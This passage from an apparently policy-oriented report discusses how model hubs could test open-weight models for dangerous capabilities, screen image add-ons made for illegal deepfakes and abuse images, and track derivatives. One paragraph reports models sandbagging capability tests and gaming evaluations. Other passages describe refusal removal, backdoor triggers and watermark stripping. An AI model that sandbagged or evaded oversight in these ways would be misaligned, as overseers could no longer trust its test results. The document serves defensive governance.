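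Filtering had less encouraging results at OpenAI, which removed hazardous biology from the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount of material from several other biology datasets. To see whether this had helped, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. After both models were given the same training to stop refusing, gpt-oss was no worse at biology than its general ability would predict.

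The two results may differ because the teams filtered differently. Casper and colleagues suggest that filtering works better for a whole field of science than for a narrow topic, and that it does little to change general tendencies such as toxic language. They consider it an open question whether filtering could help with hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that somebody gives it later. If a user supplies a dangerous document, or a search tool that can find one, the model may be able to follow it even though it learned nothing about the subject in training. A worst-case test of a filtered model should therefore give the model access to documents and a browser, or the test will make it look safer than it is.

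A hub can't tell from the weights alone how well a developer filtered the training data. It could ask the developer to describe the filter and how much data it removed, but Casper and colleagues find that the documents published with models often leave this out.

### What a hub could afford to run

A hub has the weights and can modify them as freely as an attacker can, so it avoids the access limits that often hinder tests of closed models. The main obstacles are money, skill, time and security.

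A full worst-case test is far too expensive to apply widely. OpenAI assumed that its attacker had a budget of $1 million at the low end. If a hub spent that much on each of the roughly 2,400 new models that Hugging Face receives every day, testing would cost $2.4 billion a day. Most uploads are small and would need much less, but the largest open models are expensive to run and even more expensive to train further.

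A tester would need specialists as well as money. OpenAI needed biologists to write questions and provide human scores, and engineers who knew how to train a model well. Few organisations have both. Poor fine-tuning can miss an ability that a better team would find, and the tester may then report that the model is safe.

The work is also slow compared with the pace of releases. Two of the three open models in OpenAI's comparison came out too late for SecureBio to include them in its part. A developer would probably have to begin testing well before it wanted to publish, and a hub that first received the model on the day of upload would have to delay making it available.

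Testing also creates dangers. Questions about biological threats, and especially their reference answers, could help someone who wants to cause harm, so testers often use harmless substitutes that require similar skills, as OpenAI did for most of its biology tests. The substitutes are safer to share but leave more doubt about what a high score means. A successful worst-case test also produces a more dangerous model than the one it started with. OpenAI did not release its modified versions and described its methods only in general terms. A hub that automated such tests would make thousands of modified models, and the break-in at Hugging Face shows that it couldn't assume they would stay on its servers.

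Finally, some models may behave differently during a test. According to Tse and colleagues, the International AI Safety Report 2026 found that the most advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which is called evaluation awareness, and exploit loopholes in the tests. A model might refuse more often when it recognises a refusal test, and perform below its ability when it recognises a capability test. Standard public tests are probably the easiest to recognise.

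Fine-tuning a model to do its best on dangerous tasks rewards it for showing what it can do, so it should reduce this problem, though it may not eliminate it. Evaluation awareness is probably a minor concern for the small derivatives that make up most uploads, but for the few frontier models it is another reason to distrust a good result from an automatic test.

These constraints leave a hub with a choice of tests that become more useful as they become harder to automate:

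| Test | Where a hub could use it | What the result could justify |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | Every chat model | Information for users, but no blocking |
| Short capability test with harmless questions | Most language models | A closer look if the score is high |
| Standard tampering test | Selected models, with secure computers | A closer look, or a delay if the modified model does very well |
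| Full worst-case study | A few of the most capable models | A decision on whether to publish the weights |

None of these should lead to automatic rejection. A model built to help with vaccine research may score high on a biology test, and even the standard tampering test needs a person to interpret it.

For the most capable models, the developer or an independent laboratory would have to do the testing before upload. The hub's automatic check could then just confirm that a report exists, that it gives the hash of the exact file being uploaded, and that it states what kind of attacker the testers assumed. The check could not confirm that the testers had tried hard enough, so someone with the right expertise would still have to read the report.

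## Can distributors screen out models built to make illegal images?

Distributors can easily screen out models whose purpose is plain from what comes with the file, such as its name, tags and sample pictures, but an uploader who hides the purpose can often get through. Running the model would reveal more, but the test may itself be a crime if it produces a sexual image of a child or an intimate image of a real adult without that adult's consent.

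### Add-ons trained on one person

Many of these models are small add-ons to an open-weight image generator, such as Stable Diffusion or Flux. People make them with a technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which teaches the generator a particular face, body or act. The generator stores its weights in large tables. For each table W that the add-on changes, it supplies two much smaller tables, B and A, and the software uses W + BA instead of W. If W has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, it contains 9 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain only 96,000, about 1% as many. The add-on is therefore quick to train and easy to share, and its weights don't include the name of any person it was trained to depict.

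In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute searched the metadata of models on Civitai and Hugging Face for variants that generate images of identifiable people. They found almost 35,000, mostly on Civitai, and 96% depicted women. The subjects ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Making a variant took as few as 20 pictures and as little as 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

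People had downloaded these variants almost 15 million times since November 2022, an average of about 430 times each. Many carried tags such as "porn" or "nude", but some may have had innocent uses. Downloads also do not measure how many images people made. The method misses any model whose uploader left the person's identity out of the metadata.

For images of children, the evidence comes mainly from abuse investigators. According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026), offenders train ordinary image models on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and some sell the results. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, discovered an anonymous web page with links to models of 128 named victims. In 2025 it identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos, compared with about 13 the year before. These figures show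 that the problem is growing fast, but they don't measure how many of the models are on public hubs.

### What a hub can read without running the model

A hub can generally examine whatever an uploader supplies, and a program can do most of the work.

| What the hub checks | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Name, tags and description | Models with a stated sexual purpose or a named subject | Coded names, blank descriptions, instructions posted elsewhere |
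| Sample images | Known abuse images, sexual pictures of a recognisable person | Models with innocent samples or none |
| Hash of the file | Exact copies of models the hub has already removed | Copies that someone has merged, compressed or saved again |
| Links to a named person | Celebrities, people whose social media accounts the page mentions | Private individuals whom nobody at the hub would recognise |
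| Disclosed training data | Captions or pictures that show what the model learned | Data that the uploader deletes, falsifies or never supplies |

Text is the easiest of these to check and to change. The Oxford team found tens of thousands of models through their metadata, so the hubs could have found them too. But once uploaders know about a filter, they can replace a name with initials and explain them in a private chat group.

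A hub can check sample images using perceptual hashes, which are fingerprints that stay nearly the same when somebody resizes a picture. Police forces and charities share lists of these hashes for known abuse images. A newly generated image will not be on any list, so the hub also needs a classifier to estimate whether a picture is sexual and whether the person looks like a child. The classifier will sometimes misjudge young-looking adults.

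Training data can be easy to inspect. Some popular programs for making LoRAs write the number of training images and the words from their captions into the header of the finished file. An uploader can delete this information, but many probably don't know it is there. If the uploader also shares the training images, the hub can compare them with lists of known abuse images. In 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory did this for LAION-5B, the collection of web images used to train early versions of Stable Diffusion, and found more than 1,000 confirmed abuse images.

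Checking files one at a time cannot catch harmful combinations. One add-on may reproduce a woman's face and show only ordinary portraits as samples, while another, from a different uploader, makes any subject nude. Each could pass the check alone, but a user who loads both can make nude images of the woman, which neither page advertised.

The checks would also flag lawful models. People train models on their own faces, and performers can license theirs. Models that generate pornography of invented adults are legal in many places, so a sexual tag alone is weak evidence that a model was built to make illegal images. A sexual tag combined with a person's name is much stronger evidence, though the name may belong to a fictional character or to several people.

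### Civitai bans models of real people

Civitai used to allow AI models that depict real people while forbidding users to make sexual images of them. In May 2025 it banned all models and images of real people. Civitai told users it had to make the change to continue talks with specialist payment companies, and also cited new laws. Its card processor stopped serving it that month anyway, because the site still allowed explicit AI images of invented people.

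Pressure from payment companies thus led to a stricter rule than years of complaints about deepfakes had. But similar pressure a month earlier had led Civitai to ban several kinds of sexual content that payment companies disliked, even though it was legal. A minimum check should not depend on what card processors are willing to be associated with.

Users had started saving the models before Civitai removed them. In July 2025 the technology news site 404 Media reported that more than 5,000 had been re-uploaded to Hugging Face in an effort organised on the chat service Discord. That is about a seventh of the Oxford team's count, although the two figures come from different methods and some copies will have gone elsewhere. The ban still had some value, because Civitai had offered a searchable catalogue with sample pictures and a tool for generating images on its own site. But the episode shows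 why hubs need to share hashes of removed models.

### Why a successful test may be a crime

The obvious way to test whether an image model can make a prohibited image is to prompt it for one, but if the model generates the image, the tester has made it. UK law prohibits making, possessing or distributing sexual abuse images of children, including AI-generated ones. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) acknowledged that companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they test for this, so developers can't verify that their safeguards work.

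Testing for intimate images of adults is also risky. Since 6 February 2026 it has been an offence to create, or ask someone else to create, a fake intimate image of an adult without consent or a reasonable belief in consent (Ministry of Justice, 2026). A hub could test a general "nudification" tool, which undresses people in photographs, on pictures of volunteers, but it could not test an add-on trained on one woman's face without her consent. Consent is not a defence when the images are of children.

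A tester could use harmless substitutes, such as checking separately whether a model can draw clothed children and nude adults, because a model that can do both may be able to combine them. However, this test would also flag many general image models, and it would not distinguish them from a model trained on abuse images.

### The UK offences and the testing power

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes the tools themselves illegal. It became law on 29 April 2026, but only some of it came into force on 29 June, according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a briefing for police by the law firm DWF.

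The offence concerning intimate images of adults was among those that took effect in June. It applies to anyone who makes, adapts, supplies or offers a generator of fake intimate images, and the maximum sentence is three years in prison. Under section 99 of the Act, a tool counts as such a generator if a reasonable person would consider it to be for that use. A defendant has a defence if they prove that they took all reasonable steps to prevent its use on people who had not consented. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on the offence in October.

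A separate offence covers generators of child sexual abuse images, including possession of one, and carries a maximum sentence of five years. The definition includes "information in electronic form", so a file of weights counts. But the offence was not yet in force in the official text of 25 August 2026, which gave no starting date. By default, the Secretary of State sets the starting date for the Act's provisions by regulations. Unless ministers have set one since August, possessing such a model is still not an offence in December, although making child sexual abuse images with it is.

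Neither offence requires a hub to search for these models. An internet service that stores a user's file is exempt if it did not know what the file was at upload and promptly removes it or disables access once it knows. A hub therefore loses the exemption if its staff confirm a suspicion but leave the model online while they debate policy. The exemption covers storage, so a site that also runs users' models on its own servers would probably need another defence.

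The Act also lets ministers protect authorised testers from prosecution for testing whether a model was built to make prohibited images, or whether an ordinary model could make them. The power covers child sexual abuse material, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. According to the memorandum, ministers can attach safety conditions, charge fees and make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine.

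However, nobody can use the power until ministers make regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve in draft, and the Secretary of State then authorises each tester. The government's factsheet of May 2026 describes the power but names no authorised tester. A hub should not assume that it can test models by generating images until it has its own authorisation. The Act contains a defence for people acting to prevent or detect crime, but the accused has to prove it, so it is a poor basis for a routine automated check.

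### The EU bans that began on 2 December

The EU amended its AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* confirms that the amendment's bans on systems for making these images have applied since 2 December 2026.

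The bans apply to providers, who put an AI system on the market or into service, and to deployers, who use one. A provider breaks the law if it intends the system to make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), a provider can also be liable without that intention if such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and it did not take reasonable and adequate measures to prevent them. A deployer breaks the law only if it uses a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material.

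A hub that only hosts other people's files is neither a provider nor a deployer, so the AI Act's bans don't oblige it to screen uploads. It could become a provider by offering an image generator under its own name. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires hosts to deal with illegal content. It is less clear how far the bans apply to a hobbyist who uploads an add-on for free, because the AI Act was written mainly for commercial suppliers and distinguishes a complete system from a bare model.

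Open-weight developers get no general exemption. The regulation's introductory text suggests measures such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output. Providers should allow for people getting round these measures "without significant technical modification". Switching off a separate filter would hardly count as significant, so a developer who publishes weights would be unwise to rely on one. Retraining the model might count, but the text sets no threshold. If people get round the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for the way it released the system.

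The EU text is more helpful on testing than UK law. It says the ban on systems for making child sexual abuse material should not prevent legitimate tests of whether a system complies. But this allowance depends on a defence under national law, so a hub would still need to check the criminal law of the country where it runs the test.

### Which models a minimum check should stop

A minimum check should include screening for models built to make illegal images, provided the screening relies on evidence the hub can lawfully inspect. The hub could automatically refuse exact copies of models it has removed, and hold any upload whose sample images match known abuse images. If a model's page or file header links a child or a real person with sexual content, the hub should also hold the model until a trained reviewer has looked at it. The reviewer can often decide from the page and the uploader's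 other models, without generating any images.

Add-ons that reproduce a real person need a stricter rule because users can combine them with other models. The hub could require evidence of the person's consent even if the samples are innocent. This would stop some lawful satire and make the hub handle sensitive documents, but a rule against only openly sexual models would be too easy to evade. Uploaders could still conceal whom a model depicts, so passing the check would mean only that the hub had found no sign of a prohibited purpose.

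General-purpose image models need different treatment. The UK government says its offence concerning child abuse images targets offenders who optimise models to create them, and will not criminalise AI developers whose models others misuse. A hub that blocked every model capable of producing a prohibited image might have to block most general image generators, and it couldn't lawfully test for that capability. It could instead require developers to explain how they removed abuse images from the training data and which safeguards remain in the weights after download. For the most widely used generators, an authorised tester could examine the model on its own secure computers and send the hub only a result, so that the hub's staff never have to create or see the images.

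## Does a pass carry over to modified copies?

A pass applies to one exact file, so a modified copy needs its own, but the hub may not have to repeat every test. Most earlier results still hold after a model is converted to another file format, but almost none do after it is merged with another model. Modified copies make up a large share of what hubs hold, so the rule for them will largely determine how much work a minimum check involves.

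### Tying a pass to a file

A program can compute a hash from any file. The usual method, SHA-256, always produces 64 characters. They begin 2cf24dba for a file that contains only the word "hello" and 185f8db3 if the word is "Hello". Changing one weight out of nine billion changes a model's hash just as completely. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

A signature also identifies the publisher. Suppose a developer publishes a model as two files, the weights and a chat template. A program lists both files with their hashes in a manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes, and the developer signs the manifest with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature, then recompute the hashes. If someone has altered the template, its hash won't match the manifest. If they have altered the manifest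 too, the signature will be invalid.

An attacker can validly sign a backdoored model, so a signature doesn't show that a model is safe. But a signature can make the hub's pass hard to forge. The hub could sign a statement that gives the model's hash, the tests it ran and the results, and people could check that statement wherever they got the file.

A common standard for signing models exists. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) presented it for the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the standard, says it covers models of any format or size. Publishers can sign with their own keys or use Sigstore, a service that links a signature to an online identity.

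Nvidia has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF names NGC and Google's Kaggle as examples of hubs that have built in the standard, but not Hugging Face, which has far more derivatives. OpenSSF also points out that uploading a file to a hub doesn't show that it matches what the developer meant to train. Signing the model straight after training would help.

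### What each change leaves intact

The table shows which results a hub could reasonably reuse. It is based on how each change works, not on experiments that repeated safety tests on many derivatives.

| Change | What happens to the weights | Results that could still hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format conversion | They stay the same in a different type of file | Backdoor search and capability tests | Scan of the new file and its chat template |
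| Compression | Rounding changes nearly all of them slightly | Worst-case capability test, approximately | File scan, backdoor search and refusal test |
| Small adapter | The original file stays the same, and a second file modifies its effect | All results for the original used alone | File scan and purpose screening of the adapter, and tests of the two together |
| Fine-tuning | Further training changes some or all of them | Worst-case test, if the testers' training went further | File scan, backdoor search, refusal test and purpose screening |
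| Merging | A program combines the weights of several models | None with much confidence | Everything |

For conversion and compression, the hub can often check the uploader's work by repeating it. The uploader names the original, the software and the settings, and the hub runs the same process and compares the hashes. If they match, the uploader has added nothing. The hub could quickly check many GGUF versions of popular models this way. But a match wouldn't rule out a backdoor that the original developer designed to work only after rounding, and compression can bring back knowledge that a developer tried to remove.

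The worst-case test carries over best because it tested modified copies. A hobbyist's fine-tuned gpt-oss is unlikely to be more dangerous than the versions OpenAI made, because OpenAI assumed a much better-funded attacker. This is less certain if the hobbyist has specialist data that OpenAI lacked.

Merging two models is harder to assess. The simplest method averages their weights, so 0.2 in one and 0.6 in the other become 0.4. The merged model is untested, even if both originals passed every test. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) explains that people merge models to combine their skills cheaply, and those skills could include dangerous ones.

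Adapters create a different problem. The original model's hash and pass both remain valid, so a user could easily assume that the pass also covers the model combined with the adapter.

### Working out where a model came from

A hub can apply a model's results to a derivative only if it knows the derivative came from that model. Uploaders often leave out the source model or get it wrong, and some have a reason to lie about it.

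*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) concludes that measuring how far a model's weights are from those of the suspected original is not a feasible way to prove ownership. It compared Llama 2 7B with 14 other models of the same design. Eleven were derivatives, with average distances from 0.7 to 189. The three unrelated models were between 115 and 145 away, so one derivative, a mathematics model called Llemma, was further from Llama 2 than any of them.

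That conclusion is too pessimistic for a hub's purposes. In the same results, a cut-off of 100 would have correctly classified ten of the eleven derivatives and all three unrelated models. The sample is tiny, and someone hiding a model's origin could reorder its neurons, which changes the positions of the weights without changing what the model does. But a hub only needs to confirm an honest uploader's claim about which model the upload was derived from. If the distance is too great, the hub can treat the upload as a new model.

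The study's own method plants a fingerprint in the model before release. The developer trains the model to answer a secret string of odd characters with a chosen word, here the Japanese for "hedgehog". All 11 language models tested learned the response, and it survived later fine-tuning. The fingerprint is technically a harmless backdoor, so a backdoor scanner might flag it. The method also doesn't help with the many models that developers have already released without a fingerprint.

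A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's output that a detector can recognise. In an open-weight model, the developer has to build it into the weights, because users can switch off separate software. *MarkTune* (2025) measured how well one such watermark survives changes, using a detector set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts:

- It recognised 96.4% of texts from the unmodified model.
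- After pruning, which removes some of the weights, it recognised 83.8%.
- After compression to 8 bits per weight, it recognised 75.4%.
- After an equal merge with another model, it recognised 58.4%.

These rates would be poor for identifying a single text, but a hub can generate as many texts as it likes. The detector would flag about 12 out of 20 texts from the merged model, and usually none out of 20 from an unmarked model.

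Results for other watermarks vary. *OpenStamp* (2026) found that detection remained high after compression, even to 4 bits, but that fine-tuning weakened every watermark it tested. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) describes a watermark designed to survive merging, and in its tests merged models were easier to recognise than models that had only been fine-tuned. Tse and colleagues warn that users can remove these watermarks by fine-tuning the model or editing its weights. Watermarks are therefore more useful for tracing careless copying than for catching someone determined to hide a model's origin.

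Tracing is even harder when a company offers a model only through an API. *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) considers a company that fine-tunes an image generator on illegal material and claims to be serving the original. An auditor can't compare the weights, so they have to judge from the images alone.

### What happened to licence restrictions

Some developers publish weights under licences that forbid certain harmful uses. These restrictions are listed on a modified copy's page only if the uploader copies them there, and the same would be true of a safety-check pass recorded this way.

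In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) collected data on 2,142,823 public model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025. They extracted about 1.03 million links between models and their derivatives from tags, descriptions and file names. A program then classified each model's licence by whether it restricted use on ethical grounds. According to human judgements, 96% of the restrictions it reported were real, and it found 91% of those that existed.

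One study followed 133,812 descendants of 1,916 original models with visible restrictions for up to ten steps. The restrictions had a half-life of 1.31 steps. At that rate, about 59% would remain after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three.

Xu and colleagues also asked whether anyone could tell from public information which restrictions applied. This was possible for only 38% of direct derivatives. The share was sometimes above half over the next three steps, then fell to 26% at step six and 9% at step seven. They call step seven the "governance horizon" because the share first drops below their chosen limit of 20% there.

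The horizon matters less than you might expect from its name, because few downloads go to models two or more steps from the original. The 38% for direct derivatives is more worrying, because those are the derivatives people use most.

People drop licence restrictions even more often when they build models into applications. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found that licences written specifically for AI models carried over in only 4.2% of these cases. The legal obligations may still apply when the licence label is missing. For example, the licence for the image generator FLUX.1 dev, available on Hugging Face, extends its restrictions to any derivative. But *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) notes that no court has settled what counts as a derivative of a model.

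Many popular models have no such restrictions to pass on. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 61.4% of the top 500 models used permissive licences.

Uploaders have little reason to copy a restriction to a modified model, but they would probably copy a safety badge because it makes their model look trustworthy. The hub should therefore issue the badge itself and display it only when the file's hash matches that of the tested file.

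Xu and colleagues also simulated ways to restore missing licence information. One rule gave a model the strictest licence among its parents. This did not move the horizon when the hub enforced it for fewer than half of the affected models, because many families had no labelled ancestor to inherit from. Another rule gave every affected model a definite status, treating it as restricted if it had no licence to inherit. At 75% enforcement, this moved the horizon from seven steps to about 20 on average.

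For safety checks, the equivalent would be to require every uploader to name the original model or state that there isn't one. If the uploader did neither, the hub would treat the model as new and unchecked. Evidence from software packages suggests that this can work. Xu and colleagues found that licence restrictions also weakened among Python packages, but levelled off after about two steps instead of disappearing. They attribute the difference to the explicit, machine-readable references between packages.

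### The EU's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act gives the "provider" of a general-purpose model legal duties, such as documenting it, but does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. According to the copy published by PPC Land (2025), the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a modifier as a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

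Take a hypothetical model with 8 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens. A common estimate of training compute multiplies the two numbers together and then by six:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

The threshold is a third of this, or 2.4 × 10²³ operations. Fine-tuning the whole model on 10 million tokens takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, which is 500,000 times less. To become a provider, someone would need to train it on more than 5 trillion tokens.

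If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, a fixed threshold applies. For most models it is a third of 10²³ operations, which this modifier would reach after about 700 billion tokens. For models that the Act classes as having systemic risk, it is a third of 10²⁵.

A modifier who crosses the threshold generally has to document only the modification. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to have it too, and the modifier must notify the European Commission and take on the additional duties. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning will fall below the threshold and that the guidelines are not legally binding, though the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

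The criterion is a poor guide to which derivatives need another safety check. Planting the "hedgehog" fingerprint in the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 took less than a minute on one Nvidia A100 chip. Even at the chip's full rated speed, that is about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations, and the one-third threshold for that model is nearly 3 million times higher. An attacker could plant a harmful response with just as little computing, and removing a model's refusals or teaching an image generator one woman's face also takes little. The criterion would not cover any of these three changes, yet it could cover a company that spent months teaching a model a new language.

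The Commission designed the criterion to decide who has to do the paperwork, and described it as mainly forward-looking because few modifications would reach it. The Commission also says the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a modification above the threshold will alter systemic risk, which suggests that the provider should try to foresee the effects of those below it. A worst-case test before release is the most direct way to do that.

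*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, compares measuring changes in behaviour directly with indirect measures such as compute and the amount of training data. A tester could give the original and the derivative the same questions and see how their answers or abilities differ. This would catch a loss of refusals however few resources the change took, but it would miss a backdoor unless one of the questions contained the trigger.

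### Three rules for derivatives

The simplest rule is to recheck everything. This doesn't depend on knowing the original, so it works even when a copy is falsely labeled. It is practical for file scans, which take seconds, and for reading a model's page and header. It would be very demanding for backdoor searches and impossible for full worst-case studies.

Letting every derivative inherit the original's pass would require almost no extra work, but attackers could exploit it. They could add a backdoor to a popular model that had passed, truthfully name the original, and receive a pass for the backdoored copy.

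Rechecking on a trigger falls between the two, and its value depends on the trigger. Compute is a bad trigger, as the fingerprint shows. The uploader's description of the change is also weak, because a malicious uploader will call it minor. Better triggers are facts the hub can establish itself, such as new code, a new template, or weights it can't reproduce from the original. A change of purpose should also count. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that reusing a system in a high-risk area can bring new legal duties.

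A hub can use different rules for different checks. It should scan every file and screen every upload for an illegal purpose, because both checks need few resources and even a small adapter can fail them. If the weights have changed and a suitable scanner exists, the hub should require a new backdoor search, though it could give low priority to compressed copies that it has reproduced. Fine-tuned copies should routinely inherit only worst-case results, and only up to the level of effort that the testers assumed. A merged model should not inherit even those, since the other model in the merge may contribute something the testers never saw.

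A known problem should carry over to modified copies much more readily than a pass. If someone finds a backdoor in an original model, the hub should immediately mark all its known derivatives for rechecking, because the backdoor may have survived in them. The hub can also recheck models it only suspects are derivatives, since a wrong guess would just lead to an unnecessary test. It shouldn't grant a pass based on such guesses, because a mistake could put a harmful model on people's computers.

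## What does optional quality and policy review add?

Optional review can tell a buyer who is responsible for a model, how its developer made it and what it is suitable for. It gives little protection against people who mean harm, because they won't apply for it. Much of what hubs offer today is also closer to self-description than to review, since developers write the documents and nobody has to check them.

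### What developers can volunteer today

The most common document is the model card, a page that describes a model's purpose, training and limitations. Researchers at Google proposed it in 2019 and Hugging Face later adopted it, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, a position paper from August 2026. Standard templates have sections on bias, risks and limitations, but developers can leave these sections out.

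Developers can also control who downloads a model through what Hugging Face calls gating, which is off by default. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* explains that gating automatically approves anyone who agrees to share their personal information, unless the developer chooses to approve each person. Developers can withdraw access later, but this only stops further downloads.

In *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2024) point out that hubs don't verify the contact details people give, and suggest that some gating may be "friction theatre". Stricter gates can fail too. Meta at first gave only researchers access to LLaMA, but somebody soon put the weights on a file-sharing network. Gating works better for a staged release to a few known partners than for long-term control.

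A hub can also verify publishers by confirming that an account belongs to the company it names. This would have helped the people who downloaded the fake OpenAI Privacy Filter, but it doesn't show whether a real company's model is any good.

Cloud catalogues go further, but only for some models. For the models it sells directly, Microsoft reviews each one against its own Responsible AI standards, publishes reports on risks and limitations, and provides customer support. Partners and the community provide the vast majority of models in its Foundry catalogue and support them, with varying levels of service. Microsoft's terms class the models it doesn't sell directly as "Non-Microsoft Products". Nvidia's signatures on its own models in the NGC catalogue confirm a file's origin, not its quality.

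### What 500 model cards left out

According to the position paper, 498 of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 had a model card, and 425 named a licence. Safety-specific fields were present for 376, but only 106 referred to an acceptable use policy, which lists the uses the developer forbids.

These figures probably overstate how much safety information the cards contain, because the analysis relied on keywords. For example, 256 models had at least one keyword for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. Those keywords include any word that begins with "capabilit", so a card that mentioned a model's coding capabilities would count.

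Passages that do discuss safety are often too vague to use. Many warn that a model may generate harmful content but don't describe the tests the developer ran or the conditions in which the safeguards failed. Developers also rarely disclose in a standard way which other models influenced theirs. A model trained on another model's answers, or whose own answers were judged by another model, can pick up that model's biases and patterns of refusal.

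### A safety card, a use policy and a licence

The position paper proposes a safety card that gives facts about the model, an acceptable use policy that sets rules for using it, and a licence that makes those rules legally binding.

The safety card is the most useful of these for a reviewer because other people can check its claims. The developer names the original model and any others that supplied training examples or feedback. They describe how the model responds to direct requests for harmful help, to the same requests disguised as fiction, and to gradual pressure over a long conversation. They also state how much effort it took to bypass the safeguards and what they did not test. For Jackrong's version of Qwen3.5-9B, the card would list Alibaba's model as the original and, if the file's name is accurate, DeepSeek V4 Flash as the source of the training examples.

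Each card covers one release. Anyone who fine-tunes the model is expected to update the card and repeat the safety tests, but most hobbyists are unlikely to do this.

A model's use policy and its licence often conflict. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but the Qwen model cards don't mention it. Most Qwen models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which gives users broad rights without the policy's restrictions, so the policy may not bind anyone. The position paper offers a revised Apache licence with the use policy attached. This would remove the contradiction but wouldn't make the policy easier to enforce. Courts also haven't settled whether copyright protects model weights, and Apache 2.0 is mainly a copyright licence.

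The paper accepts that developers will describe their own models favourably, but argues that selective disclosure becomes harder when all three documents have to agree. That is a weak safeguard, since a developer can leave the same problem out of all three. The paper's other suggestions, outside audits and verification by the hub, are more convincing.

### How platforms have judged models

Hubs already make policy decisions about models, and Gorwa and Veale's case studies of Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai are the best account of how they do it.

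In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned a language model on more than 130 million posts from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum. He used it to post over 30,000 messages there and uploaded it to Hugging Face as GPT-4chan. Hugging Face had no content policy that covered it. The company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, first offered to leave the model online if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the interactive demo. Staff later blocked access completely, partly because they couldn't find a licence or gate that would limit the model to research.

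The following year, Hugging Face removed a model that apparently generated singing in the voice of Xi Jinping, China's leader. The company cited the licence of the underlying voice software, which forbade religious and political activities. Gorwa and Veale object that the model could produce satire that many countries would consider legitimate. GitHub had received a similar request in 2021, based on Chinese law, and seems to have refused to remove the projects worldwide.

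GitHub, which Microsoft owns, mainly hosts code, and it has faced the same kind of problem for longer:

- In 2020 it removed youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos, after a complaint from the American recording industry. It restored the program after taking legal advice and set up a $1 million fund to defend developers against such complaints.
- In 2021 it removed code that demonstrated how to attack Microsoft's email servers, which hackers were already doing. Security researchers protested that they need to share such code. GitHub then settled on a narrower rule, against using its servers to deliver malware in active attacks.
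- In 2019 it removed copies of DeepNude, a program that undressed women in photographs. Other copies were still on the site four years later.

Civitai started in late 2022 with almost no moderation. By 2023 it had rules against sexual images of real people, and its staff were supposed to review images made with any model of a real person. But this review seems to have depended on the uploader marking the model as depicting a real person. When an artist complained about models that imitated his style, Civitai's staff told him they would hold a contest for the best imitation.

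Gorwa and Veale conclude that models are hard to moderate because they are both content and tools. A model may have memorised private or copyrighted text, which makes it resemble any other illegal file. It can also do things its developer never intended. A platform can judge it by its intended use, by misuse that has already happened, or by what people might do with it. Intended use is the easiest to judge because the title and description often reveal it. This made DeepNude a simple case, unlike a general image generator.

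They doubt that a serious analysis of a model can be easily automated, and they think small companies will need outside help. They propose an "evidence pack", a standard form listing what someone must supply to show that a model is dangerous or that people are misusing it. They also want platforms to offer appeals, and are sceptical that Hugging Face should enforce whatever licence a developer writes.

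Under a two-tier regime, GPT-4chan and the singing model would pass the minimum check unless the law of the relevant country banned them, because neither contained malware or had unusual capability. The hub could refuse only its optional approval, so people could still download both. Many would find that too permissive for GPT-4chan, but the same rule would have protected the satirical singing model.

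### What has changed since

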